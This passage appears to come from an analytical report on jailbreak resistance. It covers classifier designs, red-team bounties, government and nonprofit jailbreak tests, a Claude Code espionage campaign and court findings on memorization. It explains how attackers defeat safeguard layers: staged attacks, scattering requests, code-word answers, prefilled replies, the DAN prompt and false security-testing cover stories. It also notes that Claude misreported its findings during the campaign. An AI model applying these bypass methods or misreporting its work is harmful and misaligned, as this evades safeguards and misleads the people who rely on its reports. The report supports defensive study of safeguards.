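The best-documented filters are Anthropic's. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company trains them from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the filters should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explaining the properties of household chemicals, for example, but not how to purify restricted ones. The training works as follows:

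1. A model without safety training writes requests in every category on the list, and answers to them.
2. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
3. The developers fine-tune one language model to judge prompts and another to judge answers. They add many harmless examples so that the filters don't block too much.

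After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. If a new danger appears, the developers can add it to the list and generate new training data.

### The first bounty

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 of them actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. A language model graded the answers using a checklist, and an answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail of one from a model without safeguards.

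The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task and submitted 113 reports, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. No report answered all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

They use that last figure to illustrate why partial success may not be enough. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process, the chance of getting one at all n steps is 0.6ⁿ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. But real steps are not independent or equally hard, and an attacker can look elsewhere for a missing answer.

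The result is less impressive than the number of hours makes it look, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for any commercial chatbot. However, many of the best reports succeeded more by exploiting the grading than by getting past the filters. Participants reworded the questions until they were almost harmless, or got very long answers that happened to cover enough of the checklist.

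One report seemed to answer everything because a software fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. A laboratory test of the classifier alone would have missed this fault.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed, using a random sample of the participants' prompts:

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
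| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training stopped very few of these attacks. The first figure is low because many participants had changed the meaning of the question to get past the filters. An improved set of classifiers did even better on the same prompts while refusing only about 1.7% of ordinary traffic, but nobody had designed those prompts to defeat it.

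The researchers trained smaller classifiers, meant for practical use, to block chemical-weapons information. These raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In automated tests with unfamiliar jailbreaks, the model refused more than 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without.

### Filters that read the whole exchange

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that red-teamers found 13 serious flaws in a usable version of this design. A flaw counted as serious if the attack got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail. Four of the attacks got answers to all eight, and finding one took 27 hours on average.

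Many attacks exploited the separation between the two classifiers. An attacker could scatter a request through harmless text so that the input classifier missed it, or have the model answer in code words that the output classifier couldn't interpret without the prompt. Anthropic therefore replaced both with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. This took 50% more compute, so the company then added a smaller classifier to screen traffic first and ran the exchange classifier only on the roughly 10% that the smaller one flagged.

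The January 2026 version replaces that smaller classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations of the chat model itself:

probe score = w · (activations) + b

The chat model has already computed the activations, so the probe costs almost nothing. For one open model with 27 billion weights, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion. The software averages the score over recent tokens, so that one odd word doesn't stop a reply. If the average is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

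final score = 0.55 · (probe score) + 0.45 · (classifier score)

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a combined score of −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the reply would continue, because the classifier's score indicating that it was harmless outweighed the probe's score indicating harm. Combining the two helps because they tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four systems. Computing costs are relative to the oldest one:

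| System | Computing cost | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier (January 2026) | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest system. They found one serious flaw, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

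The newest system clearly uses less compute, but the tests don't establish that it is stronger than the exchange classifier. If the two were equally weak, and every attempt had the same chance of success, testers would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one flaw in the newest system. If it were as weak as the oldest system, that chance would be about 12%. The tests also differed in the questions, the payments and the models being guarded.

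The absence of a universal jailbreak can be put into numbers in a similar way. If testers find them at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,736 hours is

e^(−1736r)

This is 5% when r is one per 580 hours, so the test can't rule out a slightly lower rate. Ten people working full time would put in 580 hours in about a week and a half. The calculation also assumes that attackers are no more skilled than the participants, and skill evidently matters. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the program found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

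An average refusal rate can also hide which users are wrongly refused most often. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. In August 2026, Anthropic announced an update for Claude Fable 5, which switches to a less capable model when its filters flag a biology question (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The update cut these switches by about 85%. Anthropic said the change substantially reduced false positives, and that users should see far fewer switches on everyday health questions, such as those about lab results and symptoms.

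### Beating the layers one at a time

Companies often defend layered safeguards on the grounds that an attack has to get through all of them, but layering protects much less if the attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt. Suppose a service has three layers, and each lets through one random attempt in 100. If their mistakes are independent, only one random attempt in a million gets through all three. An attacker who knows which layer blocked each attempt can work on the layers separately, which might take about 100 attempts per layer, or 300 in all.

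McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this idea in *STACK* (2025). They built a pipeline from open models, with classifiers on the input and the output. The pipeline reduced the success rate of existing attacks to zero on a set of requests about catastrophic misuse. A staged attack, which defeats the components one after another and then combines the results, succeeded 71% of the time with black-box access. The attack still succeeded 33% of the time when they developed it without access to the target pipeline.

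No company used this pipeline, so the 71% isn't an estimate for Claude or ChatGPT. The result does show that a pipeline can stop every ordinary attack it is tested on and still have a serious weakness to a staged one. A service can make staged attacks harder by hiding which layer blocked a request. Banning accounts would also help, since the attacker has to fail many times before succeeding.

### The UK government's testers

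The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, has spent about two years attacking the safeguards of leading AI companies. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, its red team has jailbroken every model it has tested, although some safeguards now take much more time and expertise to break.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the red team, reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. That increase is 42-fold, so this is probably the same comparison.

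The increase doesn't apply to everything a chatbot should refuse. Davies reported that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while other harmful content took ten minutes. Companies have evidently put their effort where they think the danger is greatest. Across the models AISI tested, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and Davies attributes the improvement to engineering work on safeguards.

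It has been difficult to prevent models from being misused for cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request in the test, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many steps. OpenAI had supplied the requests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The company then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

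AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which cites OpenAI's own safety document. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks. By then it had also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks automatically, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card*. A few skilled testers can apparently still find jailbreaks that a very large automated search misses.

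In February 2026, AISI reported that its automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, had defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 for a few hundred dollars each, using accounts exempt from bans. That price covers running the attack but not the months AISI spent developing it. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. Both companies have since added specific countermeasures.

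The attack targeted the classifiers, so AISI used a basic human-written jailbreak to get past the chat model's own refusals. AISI says such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. This agrees with Anthropic's measurements, in which refusal training stopped few of the attacks that the classifiers blocked.

AISI doubts that better classifiers alone can solve the problem and advises companies to monitor traffic across many interactions. Its attack sent more than 600,000 queries to each system, and on an ordinary account the repeated flags would probably have led to a ban. A filter that checks each exchange separately can't detect such a pattern. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, so the monitoring also has to link accounts that behave alike.

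### When there is no filter to break

Open-weight models depend far more on refusal training. In May 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every harmful request they made directly, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. When they used any of three simple jailbreaks, it complied with 98% to 100% of requests on every subject.

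They estimate that the attacks would take a person 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The quickest reused, unchanged, a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. Another supplied the beginning of the model's reply, exploiting a weakness that Qi and colleagues had measured in much smaller models two years earlier. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

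FAR.AI describes this as the success rate of low-skill attackers, but its own researchers carried out the attacks, and beginners might take longer. The researchers used DeepSeek's official online service, where the company could have filtered the requests, and any filters it had did not stop them.

People who download a model's weights can avoid its filters. A filter is a separate program, and whoever runs the model decides which other programs to run with it. DeepSeek could include a classifier in the download and require its use in the license, but the company couldn't tell whether someone had switched the classifier off.

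Developers can't avoid this problem by putting all the protection in the weights, because users can retrain them. *Illusory Safety* (2025), also from FAR.AI, found that fine-tuning could still make models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google comply with harmful requests. Only companies with closed models can screen the fine-tuning data or refuse to offer fine-tuning. Davies estimated in December 2025 that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

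How much this matters depends on what open models can do. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind the most capable models. If that gap persists, filters on a leading closed model may restrict access to a given ability for less than a year before a comparable open model is available without them. But CAISI's estimate covers general capability, and the gap could be different for weapons-related knowledge, especially if developers keep such material out of the training data.

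### Putting a price on a jailbreak

Closed models also differ greatly in how much it costs to jailbreak them. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four closed models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts this cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

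A common test allows a much fairer comparison between companies than their own figures do. The comparison also matters for safety in general, since an attacker who fails with Claude can try Grok. But the prices apply only to FAR.AI's toolkit, which recombines known techniques. AISI's experts had found universal jailbreaks in every pre-launch round for GPT-5.6. OpenAI blocked those particular attacks before release, so the two results don't contradict each other, but together they are a good reason not to treat $14,000 as the cost to a skilled attacker. FAR.AI says that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models, and that the lack of a known one doesn't certify a model as secure.

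### Results for the newest models

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the newest OpenAI model with detailed safeguard results. OpenAI first tested its refusals without any filters, using a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. The table gives the percentage of attacks that failed:

| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 | 85.8 | 97.3 |
| Biology, severe | 10.3 | 81.3 | 98.2 |
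| Violence, moderate | 21.6 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 | 90.5 | 98.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0 | 79.8 | 91.5 |

The contrast exaggerates the progress, because OpenAI's automated attackers wrote the prompts to jailbreak earlier models, which were bound to score badly. Still, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, and Astra did better than its predecessors against attackers that adapted over several turns. If these gains hold up, AISI's remark about weak refusals may be less true of Astra than of the models AISI had tested by February.

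The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that, with the filters on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

Four private red-teaming organizations searched for jailbreaks that would unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. Their failure is more informative because OpenAI told them which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, information that a staged attack needs and ordinary attackers lack. But OpenAI's own automated search, which also had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with hacking. OpenAI blocked them, and says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind.

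Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. OpenAI selected the four organizations, decided what counted as a finding and published only a summary of its safeguards report. It has a good reason to withhold the rest, because a full account would help attackers. AISI withheld its code and parts of its method for the same reason. But without these details, readers can't tell whether a test was demanding or whether a fix would stop a slightly different attack. Government testers are more independent, but they also rely on companies for access, as the unfinished check of GPT-5.5 showed.

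A public release exposes a model to attackers the developer did not choose. SC Media reported that OpenAI put about 5,000 hours of red-teaming into GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, and that at least three groups of researchers then claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic said that a bounty program of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, but a hacker claimed one shortly after the launch. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

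Such disputes are hard to settle without an agreed definition of a jailbreak, because getting one forbidden answer is very different from disabling the safeguards. Anthropic has since listed which cyber harms Fable 5's classifiers are and are not meant to block, so outsiders can at least check whether a claimed jailbreak produced something the classifiers were supposed to stop.

Published tests have not kept up with the latest releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, but no comparable jailbreak results with the filters on appear to be public for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability on a simulated company network, but with the cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show how much of that ability a member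 of the public could use.

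## Misuse, court findings and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Red-teamers record their failed attempts as well as their successes, so they can calculate a success rate. Nobody keeps such a record for people who attack chatbots outside these tests. Researchers can collect the jailbreaks these people post online, and companies sometimes describe misuse they have caught. Since late 2025, a court and a government have also taken action over what particular models produced.

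### Jailbreak prompts shared online

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources, including three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three prompt-sharing websites. Users had labeled 1,405 of them, or about 9%, as jailbreaks. The best known was DAN, short for "do anything now", which has ChatGPT play a character that ignores OpenAI's rules.

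Most people who posted jailbreaks seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and the most active refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users asked others not to post it publicly. A developer who watches only public forums may therefore learn of a jailbreak months late.

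Shen and colleagues sorted jailbreak prompts with similar wording into 131 groups. About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts, and these circulated for 42 days on average. The 11 larger groups averaged 208 days, and the basic version of DAN lasted 276 days, from January 8 to October 11, 2023. The researchers suggest that people copy and adapt the prompts that work. That is plausible, but a group with more posts is also more likely to include a late one. These figures measure how long people kept posting a jailbreak, which may have stopped working earlier.

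The researchers tested the prompts' effectiveness separately, combining five prompts from each of the 11 larger groups with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI prohibited. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 68.5%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%. However, the model answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak, partly because the subjects included political lobbying and legal advice.

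After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%, so OpenAI had apparently taught the system to recognize particular wording.

### A spying campaign with a cover story

Developers' reports on misuse sometimes show what people did with a model's answers, which a posted prompt doesn't. In November 2025, Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

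Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. The operators got around this by telling Claude that it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security firm, and by dividing the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign and that a small number of the break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the affected organizations.

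This case shows that people outside the laboratory have used prompts to get a leading model to take part in serious crime. But Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the conversations, so outsiders can't tell how much the group stole, how often Claude refused, or how far the group would have got with ordinary hacking tools.

The case is also weak evidence of how common such misuse is. A company can report only what it notices, and it chooses which cases to publish. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer has no logs to examine. A company that publishes many incidents may simply monitor its users more closely than its competitors do.

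### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The spies' cover story was believable because security testers and criminals make similar requests, such as for help finding flaws in software. This overlap was central to a dispute in June 2026, when the US government restricted a commercial model over a reported jailbreak.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, which the company describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against using it to find or exploit such flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners received it, for defensive work.

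Shortly after the launch, a hacker made the jailbreak claim that Anthropic disputed, but the government's order resulted from a separate finding by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* adds that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is said to have spoken to US officials about the capabilities of leading models in general.

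On June 12 the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the order as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

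The administration described the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, it issued the order after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable access to the model.

By contrast, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. The company objected that no leading developer could release new models if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall.

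Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

This is a good argument that the Amazon report did not reveal a new danger, because an attacker could have gotten the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result. The comparison also covers only the tasks in the report, so it can't show what someone else might have obtained with the same technique, although Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set the model apart.

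The exploit code also makes the finding harder to dismiss as a false alarm. Anthropic's list of cyber harms, published after the relaunch, includes exploit development among the uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block. By that standard, the safeguard failed at least once, even if the consequences were minor.

CNAS reports that before the release, AISI developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic said on June 12 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if AISI's jailbreak unlocked only some of the prohibited uses.

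### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks variations on that technique. CAISI staff tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

When the classifier blocks a request, the service tells the user and sends it to Opus 4.8 instead. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so the change may make little difference to what someone could learn from this technique unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene.

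The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Users had already complained that the original safeguards were too broad. The company had deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past the boundary would still not reach anything dangerous.

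The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing its national security concerns, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to analyze and approve Fable 5, according to Webindia123's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Users regained access the next day. The government approved a model with an additional safeguard, so the approval doesn't establish who had been right about the original finding.

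### Measuring how serious a jailbreak is

The two sides had no common standard for deciding whether the Amazon finding was serious. CNAS proposed four criteria on June 26, while the models were still suspended. Anthropic proposed its own four on June 30 and has been developing them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The two sets overlap considerably:

| Question | Anthropic's criterion | CNAS's criterion |
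|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help, compared with what attackers can already get? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth of capability gain | Universality |
| How easily can other people obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | None |
| Does it work in long conversations and agentic tasks? | None | Depth |

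Anthropic's draft adds up the scores on its four criteria and converts the total into a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one before. A reviewer can raise the result but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0, however widely it works.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell when no other tool could would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

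If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would probably score 0 too. CNAS also gives a low rating to help that is already available, but it has no rule that ends the assessment there, so an assessor would still have to consider whether the jailbreak worked across many subjects or in long agentic tasks.

Measuring against what is already available makes sense for a single incident, but it makes the score depend on other companies' models. If another company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, every jailbreak of Fable 5 becomes less serious on this scale, even though attackers in general have gained. A low score therefore means that a jailbreak adds little to the existing danger, which may be high.

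The proposals differ more in who does the assessing. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and use the results to choose a response, from a patch to cutting off public access. Anthropic's scale mainly gives companies and governments shared terms, though the company has also promised to give officials early access to models and safeguards. In June, an independent test like the one CNAS proposes would have been more useful than either set of criteria, because the dispute was largely about facts that only a few people could check.

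### Song lyrics in a Munich court

A court can require both sides to present evidence about a model, and a German case has led to a formal finding on memorization. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled largely in GEMA's favor. Its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

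GEMA's lawyers asked for a song's lyrics by title, then for its chorus and verses, without using a jailbreak. Some tests used customized versions of GPT-4o whose instructions described them as experts able to reproduce any lyrics correctly and completely. The chatbot returned altered but clearly recognizable lyrics without searching the web. Both sides agreed that the songs had been in the training data, and the court concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

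OpenAI argued that users could provoke such answers. As an example, it had asked the chatbot 13 small riddles, each with a one-word answer, and the answers together formed lines from two of the songs. This showed that a prompt can supply a text indirectly, but the judges found that it helped GEMA's case, because GEMA's simple questions contained far less guidance.

The court then decided that memorization counts as copying under German law. It compared a model to an MP3 file, which stores a song in compressed form, and held that nobody has to identify the particular weights that contain the lyrics. It also rejected the defense that an exception for text and data mining covered these copies. It found OpenAI, rather than the user, responsible for the answers because the prompts were simple.

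The finding agrees with the extraction studies, and the court cited some of that research. The court's test was looser than the researchers' usual requirement of 50 matching tokens, because it accepted altered lyrics if people could recognize them. The judges only had to decide whether nine texts were in two models, using the evidence that the parties submitted, and had no reason to estimate how much else the models had memorized. The case also does not measure how well refusals hold up, because the chatbot answered without refusing.

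The judgment is not final. OpenAI appealed, and the case was still pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court in September 2026, according to law firm Hogan Lovells' case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question* reports that the appeal may focus on whether memorization inside a model counts as reproduction. The higher court could therefore accept that the lyrics are in the weights and still reach a different legal conclusion.

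In July 2026, LG München I (2026) also ruled against Suno, whose software generates music. GEMA's side gave Suno the original lyrics, title and musical style of six songs, so only the music could show memorization. They entered the prompt for one song 176 times and the prompt for another four times. By its own account, GEMA then submitted the recordings that showed the copying most clearly. Picking the best results is a reasonable way to prove that a melody is in the model, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would hear it.

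The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) points out that the Suno ruling contradicts a British ruling in Getty Images' lawsuit against the company behind Stable Diffusion.

### When a model counts as anonymous

European privacy law raises a similar question. If a model's weights contain information about identifiable people, the law may apply to the model itself as well as to the data its developer collected. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed this in December 2024 in Opinion 28/2024.

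The board said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the data directly from the model or obtain it through prompts, even by accident. A model is not automatically anonymous because it consists of numbers. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. They can look at how the developer selected and cleaned the data, whether training limited the influence of individual records, and how the model performed in tests against extraction attacks.

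Refusal training can help stop prompts from revealing personal data, but it does much less to prevent direct extraction, particularly if anyone can download the weights. GPT-J would be hard to call anonymous by the board's standard, because blank email headers were enough to make it produce hundreds of real addresses. A chatbot that refuses every plain request for an address could also fail if a known jailbreak makes it reveal one. The board set no numerical limit for how unlikely extraction must be, so national regulators must judge each model individually, and their conclusions will depend on how hard testers tried to extract data.
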